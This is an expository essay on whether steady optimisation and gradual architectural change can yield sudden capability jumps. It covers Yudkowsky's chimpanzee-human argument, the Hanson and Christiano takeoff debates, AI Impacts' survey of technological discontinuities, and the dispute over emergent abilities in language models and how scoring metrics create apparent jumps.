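# Whether steady optimisation and gradual architectural change can produce a sudden jump in capability

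## The question and the argument that raised it

An optimisation process searches a large space of possible designs and finds ones that do well by some standard. In natural selection, the standard is reproduction. In gradient descent, which engineers use to train artificial neural networks, it is a numerical measure of the network's errors. Both processes work by small changes. A child's brain differs only slightly from its parents' brains, and a single training step changes a network's internal numbers by tiny amounts.

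The question is whether constant optimisation pressure on a gradually changing architecture can produce a sudden jump in capability. One might expect capability to rise smoothly, since the pressure is steady and every change is small. Optimisation pressure is the rate at which a process pushes a design towards its target, whatever results it gets. Architecture is the design itself, meaning the anatomy and wiring of a brain, or the structure, size and internal numbers of a neural network. A capability curve plots what a system can do against time, training steps, computing power or generations. A jump is a rise in that curve far larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same interval.

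The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that steady optimisation and gradual architectural change can produce a sudden jump in capability, citing the gap between chimpanzees and people as evidence. He made the argument in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself into world dominance within weeks. The claim about steady optimisation is narrower, and it could be right even if Yudkowsky's broader claim is wrong.

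### Natural selection as a steady optimiser

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. A variant's fitness is roughly the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave, relative to carriers of the alternatives. Greater intelligence doesn't always increase fitness, because a larger brain needs more food. Selection spreads larger brains through a population only where their advantages outweigh this drawback.

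In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky treated natural selection as one optimiser among several and rated an optimiser by its ability to hit small targets in a large search space. Almost no random arrangement of a car's parts would travel anywhere, so producing a working car takes a good deal of optimisation.

In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky calculated how much pressure selection can apply. If two parents have sixteen children and the population holds steady, on average fourteen must die or fail to reproduce. Cutting sixteen to two takes three halvings, log₂(16/2) = 3, which gives three bits of selection per generation. All traits share those three bits, so the more selection acts on one trait, the less it can act on others. This explains why selection pressure has an upper limit. Yudkowsky also asserted that the pressure stayed constant below that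 limit, but the calculation does not show this and he did not measure it.

### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky did not set his argument out in numbered form. Put together from Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and a post of the following week, it runs like this:

1. Natural selection pressed on the hominid line, the human side of the split from chimpanzees, at a roughly constant rate.
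2. Under that pressure the brain changed by small steps, and its gross anatomy did not change much.
3. Humans nonetheless came to do vastly more than chimpanzees can.
4. So a steady optimiser, working on a gradually changing architecture, can produce a jump in ability.

The anatomical premise appears again in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chimpanzees and humans both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The main gross difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. If the brain grew fourfold over the five million years that Yudkowsky allowed since the two lineages split, with 25 years to a generation, it grew by an average of less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation.

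Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) shows how odd the outcome should seem. It is an imagined dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans. The sceptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The inference sounds sensible, but the conclusion is false because chimpanzees take no part in the human exchange of ideas.

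On this account, the jump was in effective intelligence, meaning what a mind achieves in the world, and not in the machinery that produces it. Yudkowsky thought that brains themselves had improved roughly linearly or with some acceleration. He disliked plotting progress against time and wanted to plot what optimisation produced against the amount put in. In 2011 he drew that curve for the hominid line in the air with his hand, flat at first, then sharply upward, then flat again.

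The conclusion is only that steady optimisation and gradual architectural change can produce a sudden jump in capability. One genuine case is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show how often steady optimisers behave this way. A commenter under *Surprised by Brains* made the same complaint at the time, calling the dialogue a fine parable about possibility with no bearing on probability.

### Cascades and critical thresholds

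Yudkowsky's preferred explanation was a cascade, in which each improvement opens the way to the next. He guessed that the human sequence began with modelling other minds, which chimpanzees also do. Getting better at this improved self-modelling, which supported recursion (the nesting of one thought inside another), which enabled language. Language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, and eventually people chose mates for their wit. He added "or something" because the fossil record makes the order hard to recover.

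The mechanism does not depend on those details. Selection can only try designs that differ slightly from the present one, and for long stretches those designs offer little. But if one of them offers a large gain and brings another large gain within reach, results climb steeply even though the search goes no faster. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes this as "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". Yudkowsky read the history of farming in the same way. He doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He thought farming mattered because settled life led to repeated trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing.

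The hominid version has a weak point, because Yudkowsky said that politics "increased the selection pressure for outwitting", which seems to conflict with a constant background rate. Both can be true if total selection stayed constant while a growing share of it acted on wits. But in that case selection on the brain increased, so the first premise is true of selection as a whole but not of selection on the organ the argument is about.

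*Surprised by Brains* lists a critical threshold as a separate explanation for a sudden jump. On this account, thinking is such that "a single missing gear spells the difference between walking and flying". A system with nearly all the necessary parts achieves little until one more modest change makes it far more powerful.

The difference shows if one imagines undoing the last change. After a cascade, that costs one stair out of many, because the gap between chimpanzee and human is the sum of a long series of gains. After a threshold, it costs most of the gap. Intermediate creatures should differ accordingly: a cascade leaves a trail of halfway abilities behind it, and a threshold leaves hardly any. Someone watching from outside would get some warning of a cascade, if it ran slowly enough, and very little of a threshold. The two can also combine. If Anyone Builds It suggests that several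 faculties may each have had to become good enough before they worked together, in which case many gradual improvements led up to a single sudden one. (Yudkowsky named cycles as a further source of sudden change, where a process feeds its output back into itself; a self-improving AI is the case he cared about most.)

### How firmly he held it

Yudkowsky made the argument more tentatively than the slogan about stairs suggests. He wrote that the human record only lightly suggests a critical threshold, because five million years leaves time for much complex adaptation and the gap could be the sum of a cascade. In favour of a threshold, he cited the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains and the sudden improvement in human artefacts some tens of thousands of years ago. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he called his sequence an "unoriginal guess" and noted that he had a sample size of one, taken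 from an optimisation process very different from human thought.

He also conceded that evolution cannot add a missing gear. An engineer can build a machine around an empty slot and fit the last part afterwards, but in evolution every intermediate design has to be useful when it appears. In an example from the 2011 debate, a device needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only 0.5¹⁰ of individuals, about 0.1%, then have the complete set, which is too few for selection to spread the device as a unit. Each gene therefore has to be useful alongside the genes that are already common. So the brain just before the supposed last change already worked, and anyone who believes in the threshold has to explain what the change was. Yudkowsky suggested reflection, the brain's ability to model or control itself, but took the idea no further.

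Yudkowsky's other candidate explanation, a change in motivation, weakens the argument more. Perhaps individuals with much the same brainpower were more curious and applied it in new directions. Effective intelligence would still have leapt, but not because the brain's capacity to think had crossed a threshold. Yudkowsky concluded that, in that case, developers should not expect the same discontinuity in an AI, although they might find the AI useful at an earlier stage than human history suggests. He also allowed that the whole comparison might not apply to systems that programmers build.

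### Why Hanson expected gradual growth

Hanson's main reason was that complex systems such as organisms, economies and software typically improve through many small changes to many parts, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). He had argued in 2008 that when dozens of factors speed up and hold back one another, the total usually grows exponentially, with rare shifts to a faster rate. He counted three large shifts in human history: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He described them more as trend breaks, meaning lasting changes in the slope of a curve, than as jumps in its level.

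Hanson accepted that humans had far surpassed chimpanzees but disputed the cause. In 2011 he granted that some change in architecture might have let humans share culture, but held that the content they then accumulated made them powerful. Yudkowsky replied that no animal without that architecture can compete, however long it has had to accumulate content. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson attributed language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, and said that evidence of important architectural differences between humans and other primates could change his mind. His account is closer to Yudkowsky's conclusion than either man made it sound, because a modest change that makes culture possible is still a small cause with a large effect. The remaining dispute is over how fast the consequences arrive and how many more such changes are still to come.

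The answer determines how much warning a trend gives forecasters. Hanson worked through the extremes in the 2019 interview, using "lumpiness" for the degree to which progress comes in large chunks. If, for illustration, human-level AI is two centuries away on average and arrives all at once with no visible approach, the chance of its arriving next year is about 1 in 200, and the same the year after. If it is instead the sum of countless small advances, it will come within perhaps 10% of the expected date, so next year can be ruled out. The more room there is for jumps, the less reassuring a smooth record is. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page of the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement, argues that nobody could have told by looking at primate brains which of them would lead to a moon landing. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could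 overtake human workers* (2026) examines the possibility that language models gain abilities in surges, going from almost no success to almost complete success within a few years.

### Neural networks, and what "gradual" means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has many billions of parameters.

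Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. A language model learns by predicting text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, so perfect prediction would score zero. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

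w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to them, and η, the learning rate, scales the step. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. A constant η is the nearest equivalent to steady optimisation pressure, but it is imperfect because the distance the weights move also depends on the slope. With the same η, the weights can change slowly where the loss is nearly flat and quickly where it is steep.

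Scaling laws describe how loss changes from one training run to another. When researchers train a series of models with increasing size, data and computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve, close to L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where C is computing power, L₀ is a floor, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, which would be about 0.89 if b were 0.05. The law covers only the loss. Training acts on loss somewhat as evolution acts on fitness, but people want to know about the model's abilities or the animal's intelligence.

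Gradual architectural change can mean different things. Within a single training run, the weights change in small steps while the network's structure and size usually stay fixed. Between runs, developers enlarge the model, often alter its structure, and typically train it from scratch. These changes are arguably too large to call gradual. *If Anyone Builds It* gives 1.5 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3 and, on an unofficial estimate, 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, so the first increase was more than a hundredfold and the second about tenfold. Natural selection alters anatomy in far smaller steps over generations, and each new brain then does its own learning.

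Yudkowsky's argument is about anatomy changing over generations. Its closest counterpart in AI is the growth of models between training runs, since a newborn brain, like a new model, still has most of its learning to do. What a cat learns is lost when the cat dies, as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* points out. A sudden improvement within one training run is more like a change in an individual as it learns. A steady optimiser would still have produced a jump, but the jump would tell us little about why chimpanzees and humans ended up so far apart.

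## What counts as a discontinuity

People who argue about AI progress use "discontinuity" in several senses, so two people can agree on every data point and still disagree about whether the curve shows a discontinuity.

The relevant mathematical discontinuity is a jump, a point where a function approaches different values from below and from above. If a letter costs £1 to post up to 100 grams and £2 beyond that, no letter costs £1.50, whatever its weight. Measurements alone can never prove that a curve has such a point, because a continuous line can pass through any finite set of data.

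A steep continuous rise can look just as abrupt. The usual example is the S-shaped logistic curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

A logistic curve climbs from near 0 to near 1, passing one half at x = m, and k sets how steep it is. It rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4/k. If x is in years, that rise takes about a year when k is 4.4 and about five weeks when k is 44. The curve is continuous in both cases.

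A trend break is a lasting change of slope without a jump in level. Suppose a test score gains 2 points a year until 2020 and 10 points a year afterwards. The score doesn't jump in 2020, but by 2025 it is 40 points higher than it would have been on the old trend.

The practical sense of a jump compares a rise with the earlier trend, and one can measure it in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that its researchers kept extending until 2020, subtracts the years that passed from the years of progress that arrived:

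jump = (new level − old level) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

### Four choices that change the verdict

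Whether progress looks discontinuous depends first on the horizontal axis. Suppose a score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in computing power, and developers manage a tenfold increase every five years, so the score rises 2 points a year. Then one developer uses a hundred times as much computing power within a single year and gains 20 points. This is ten years of progress in one year, so the score is nine years ahead of the trend on a plot against time, but it lies on the same straight line as the earlier scores on a plot against the logarithm of computing power. An ability that appears abruptly halfway through a training run shows up as a sudden rise on a plot against training steps, while a plot of finished models shows only that the model ended up with it.

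Rescaling the vertical axis can have as large an effect. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 512 after nine years, an average gain of about 57 a year. The tenth year adds another 512, or nine years' worth at that average. On a logarithmic axis the tenth step is the same size as all the others. Stretching an axis smoothly can't remove a mathematical discontinuity, but it can create or remove a practical one. (A pass-or-fail scoring rule is not a smooth stretch, and it can produce a jump by itself.)

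Infrequent sampling can make a trend break look like a jump. In the test score example, someone who tests in 2020 and again in 2021 finds a gain of 10 points, which is five years of progress at the old rate and puts the score four years ahead of trend. Someone who waits until 2030 to test again finds a gain of 100 points and reports a 40-year jump from the same trend break.

Finally, average scores hide sudden jumps in individual skills. If a system learns a hundred skills, one each month, and masters each of them overnight, its average score still rises steadily by one point a month.

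### One curve, two spacings

A logistic curve in the logarithm of computing power shows several of these effects together. Let C be a model's computing power relative to the amount at which it succeeds at some task half the time. Setting x = ln C, m = 0 and k = 2 in the logistic formula gives a success rate of

p = C² / (1 + C²)

If a developer releases a model at every doubling of computing power, the public sees this:

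| Computing power (C) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.5% | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

That rise is quick but easy to follow. No doubling adds more than 33 percentage points, and each gain is less than four times the size of the one before.

If each model instead has a hundred times the computing power of the last, with releases at C = 0.001, 0.1 and 10, the success rates are 0.0001%, 1% and 99%. The last step is 99 times the size of the previous one, which is a jump by any practical standard. If the releases come at C = 0.01, 1 and 100, the rates are 0.01%, 50% and 99.99%, with two large steps instead of one, even though the underlying skill follows the same curve in every version.

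Plotting the logarithm of the odds of success also removes the jump. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal C², so their logarithm rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, however the points are spaced.

People who use only the released models still experience a real jump, from a tool that almost never works to one that almost always does. The developer could have trained a few models in between and watched the success rate pass 20% and 50%. On a curve like this, how much warning people get depends on whether anyone trains and tests those intermediate models.

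### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts investigated how often technologies had jumped, as a baseline for expectations about AI. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offering bounties, which Discover put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. They called a jump moderate if it exceeded ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it exceeded a hundred. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

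Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained a large one. Only 12 contained a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
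| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
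| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These counts are weak evidence about technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They treat the 32% of trends with a large, robust jump as something like an upper bound. Several famous inventions did not qualify. Penicillin produced no jump in American syphilis deaths, and there were no jumps at all in particle accelerators or telecommunications bandwidth. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

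The suggested causes differ from case to case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the jump from transatlantic flight to a threshold in range. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but none could compete for the fastest crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time an aeroplane did cross in 1919, it was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. The ballistic missile is a purer example of a threshold, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and so has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Anyone following the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

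Other jumps had much to do with money or with what people wanted to build. Grace found little reason for the Great Eastern beyond the enthusiasm of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, a critical mass below which a chain reaction can't sustain itself, and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

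The flight and the missile are better evidence that steady optimisation can produce a jump than a technology that leapt because someone multiplied its budget. In both cases, gradual gains on one measure crossed a threshold that let the accumulated gains appear at once on another. A jump caused by a sudden increase in budget shows only that a sudden cause can have a sudden effect.

Jumps also tended to coincide with trend breaks. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Land speed records had a trend break almost without a jump. Their rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the arrival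 of jet-propelled cars, but no record was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggested that jumps and trend breaks go together because the first version of a new device is usually terrible, which leaves plenty of easy improvements for the next few years. He named nuclear weapons as the clearest exception.

### The choice of metric

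Anyone can produce a jump by choosing what to measure, so the AI Impacts researchers excluded contrived measures, such as the number of live fish in Times Square or weekly seltzer deliveries to a particular street, and looked for measures of natural interest. They gave more weight to the number of events than to the number of trends that jumped, because one event can disturb many similar trends.

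This rules out silly metrics but leaves a choice among sensible ones. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and the 2,085-year jump exists only for shorter ones. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy per weight but not clearly ahead in cost. The Great Eastern's 400-year jump assumes that ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. AI Impacts used warships as a stand-in for ships in general, and their sizes better fitted a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against a hyperbola, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

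The choice of metric can also hide real jumps, and a commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained that people choose the time window and metric for that purpose. The complaint applies less to AI Impacts, because its selection favoured jumps. But its figures support a weaker version of it, that the number of jumps depends on the kind of metric. The 16 metrics for product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Smooth progress on one kind of metric is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and a claim that AI will or won't jump means little without a named metric.

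### Smooth in hindsight

Even a sensible metric may be found too late to help. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a long written exchange. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to become more useful in small steps, and any overwhelmingly powerful system to follow slightly weaker ones that already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky granted that some part of every process is continuous on some level. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was close to a self-sustaining reaction an hour before it achieved one. But he said the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He argued that historians can always find precursors, even when a change is discontinuous for the people living through it.

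Scott Alexander illustrates the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about an improvement on some benchmark. The rise from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, transforms society. Researchers later identify the right measure and find that the growth rate never changed.

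A forecaster who had the right measure when AI was at 66 could have predicted 200 for the following year. That prediction would have been very useful, but the forecaster would also have needed to know what an AI at 200 could do.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later, with Go as the test case. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky regarded it as a break in trend. Christiano answered that Go programs had been improving by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and that AlphaGo was close to that trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had gone back and "found a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again". He wanted progress measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess.

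Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which answers the charge of hindsight for Go. By his reckoning, programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's later system AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, up from five or six at the start of the conversation. But that estimate puts AlphaZero right at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, and Yudkowsky could fairly add that he remembered no one in the field announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat the best human players at Go.

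They also disagreed about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 extrapolated the falling price of computing power. Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's curve was right but his conclusions about AI were wrong, because the curve didn't account for algorithms. Christiano read the forecast as pointing to about 2030 and considered it one of the better forecasts of its time. He thought trend extrapolation had an extraordinarily good record compared with other forecasting methods, and that anyone who calls the smooth curves useless should say in advance where they will fail.

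Yudkowsky offered little of that sort. When Christiano asked whether one could at least measure the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano proposed the computing power needed to do a fixed task, or the quality of the output for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first was fine to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. The dispute about hindsight is therefore over whether Christiano's measures, which anyone can plot in advance, track what matters. Yudkowsky denies that they do. Only a record of forecasts, made on named measures before the event, could show who is right.

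### Slow takeoff

Christiano committed in advance to one measure, the output of the world economy. "Takeoff" is the transition of AI from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries and fast ones lasting minutes to days. Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling.

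Even the growth called "slow" here is much faster than current growth. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, while Alexander put the current doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% a year.

People can check whether this definition is met, but the result depends on more than AI. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until a sudden end, because output combines many separate things and because regulators would keep capable systems out of housing, medicine and much else. On his view, a smooth economic curve offers no reassurance. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, raises the related problem that AI could improve gradually yet barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it.

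A reply to that post gave a simple example in which AI can do anything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output and the total was about 1.01. AI alone therefore almost doubled total output over those four years, and ordinary growth completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. But if AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. AI has then added only 12.5% to the economy over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output has followed a smooth exponential.

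## Jumps produced by the way ability is measured

A pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look like a jump. AI researchers have argued since 2022 over how many of the sudden gains in language models come from such scoring, and whether that makes the gains less real.

### The 2022 report of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on a test of such an ability stay near chance up to some model size and are well above chance beyond it. Their examples came from published tests of several families of language model, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model receives a few solved problems and then attempts a new one without further training.

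| Task | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion |

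The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the training computation, so these results don't show how quickly the ability appeared between those two sizes.

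The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data or a different design might explain this, but Wei and colleagues knew of no experiment that separated the causes.

Wei and his colleagues also counted some techniques as emergent. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved a model with 68 billion. Another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei later compiled a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language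 Models* still recommended as comprehensive.

### Twenty correct steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. The chain length it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate when errors are rare.

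| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting 20 right | Chain completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | about 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | about 69 steps |

Raising the success rate on a single step from 0.80 to 0.99 is an improvement of less than a quarter, but it takes the model from almost certain failure on the whole task to success four times out of five. Small gains near perfection matter so much because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of chain a model can manage, as the last column shows. Researchers track frontier models by a similar quantity, the length of task a model completes half the time.

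The early part of this rise is easy to miss. Models with p of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 would complete the 20-step task 0.004%, 0.08% and 1% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, they would probably score zero, zero and one. A fourth model with p of 0.90 would score about 12, which would look like a sudden jump even though p had risen by 0.10 each time.

### The 2023 reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise in just this way. They started from a smooth scaling law for the loss on each token, a token being the word or fragment of a word that the model predicts at one time. With N for the number of parameters, and c and a as positive constants, the loss per token is

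ℓ = (c/N)^a

If ℓ is the loss per token, the probability of the correct token is p = e^(−ℓ). The probability that all n tokens of an answer are correct is about pⁿ = e^(−nℓ), while the expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p). As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls gradually, but the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero for small models and then climbs. The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is untrue but found that the formula roughly matched the published curves.

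Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, ability at problems with four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as pⁿ predicts.

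The researchers could not test other companies' models this way, so for those they used published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the 39 scoring methods used in BIG-Bench produced anything like a jump. On Wei's hand-labelled list, two methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. One was exact string match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise.

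The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often testers used each method, since a method used more often will tend to show more jumps. The researchers' test on LaMDA is more direct. On some tasks, LaMDA's scores had jumped when measured by multiple-choice grade. Those jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers.

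Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the measured ability to reconstruct images jumped. In another experiment, networks recognised handwritten digits with smoothly rising accuracy, but a jump appeared when a network had to get every digit in a set right.

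These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created the published ones. The arithmetic test compared only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, and almost any curve looks smooth through four points. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

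The formula limits how much scoring can explain. The chance of a perfect answer, e^(−nℓ), rises from 10% to 90% when nℓ falls from 2.3 to 0.105. For any fixed n, that is a 22-fold drop in the loss per token, so a longer answer moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If a model family goes from 10% to 90% on a task with ten times the computing power, its loss on that task must have fallen about 22-fold. The loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains why small models appear to have no ability, but a very fast rise also requires fast improvement on the individual steps.

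### Sharp changes on continuous scores

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the reply had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One objection is that some abilities appear abruptly even when the score gives credit for partial progress.

Wei and colleagues looked into this in their original paper by rescoring three text-writing tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for similarity to a reference answer. The jumps remained, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE can themselves change sharply when the error rate changes a little. BLEU, for instance, normally gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference.

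Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped. The loss fell steadily even in models that still scored near chance, which supports the mirage account. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for wrong options as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose. Part of the smooth improvement therefore came from a change in confidence rather than from getting better at finding the answer.

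The Brier score has the same weakness. On a question with four options, a model that puts 100% on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model identifies the right option better than chance. A smooth Brier curve, like the ones for LaMDA, could therefore hide a sudden improvement in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

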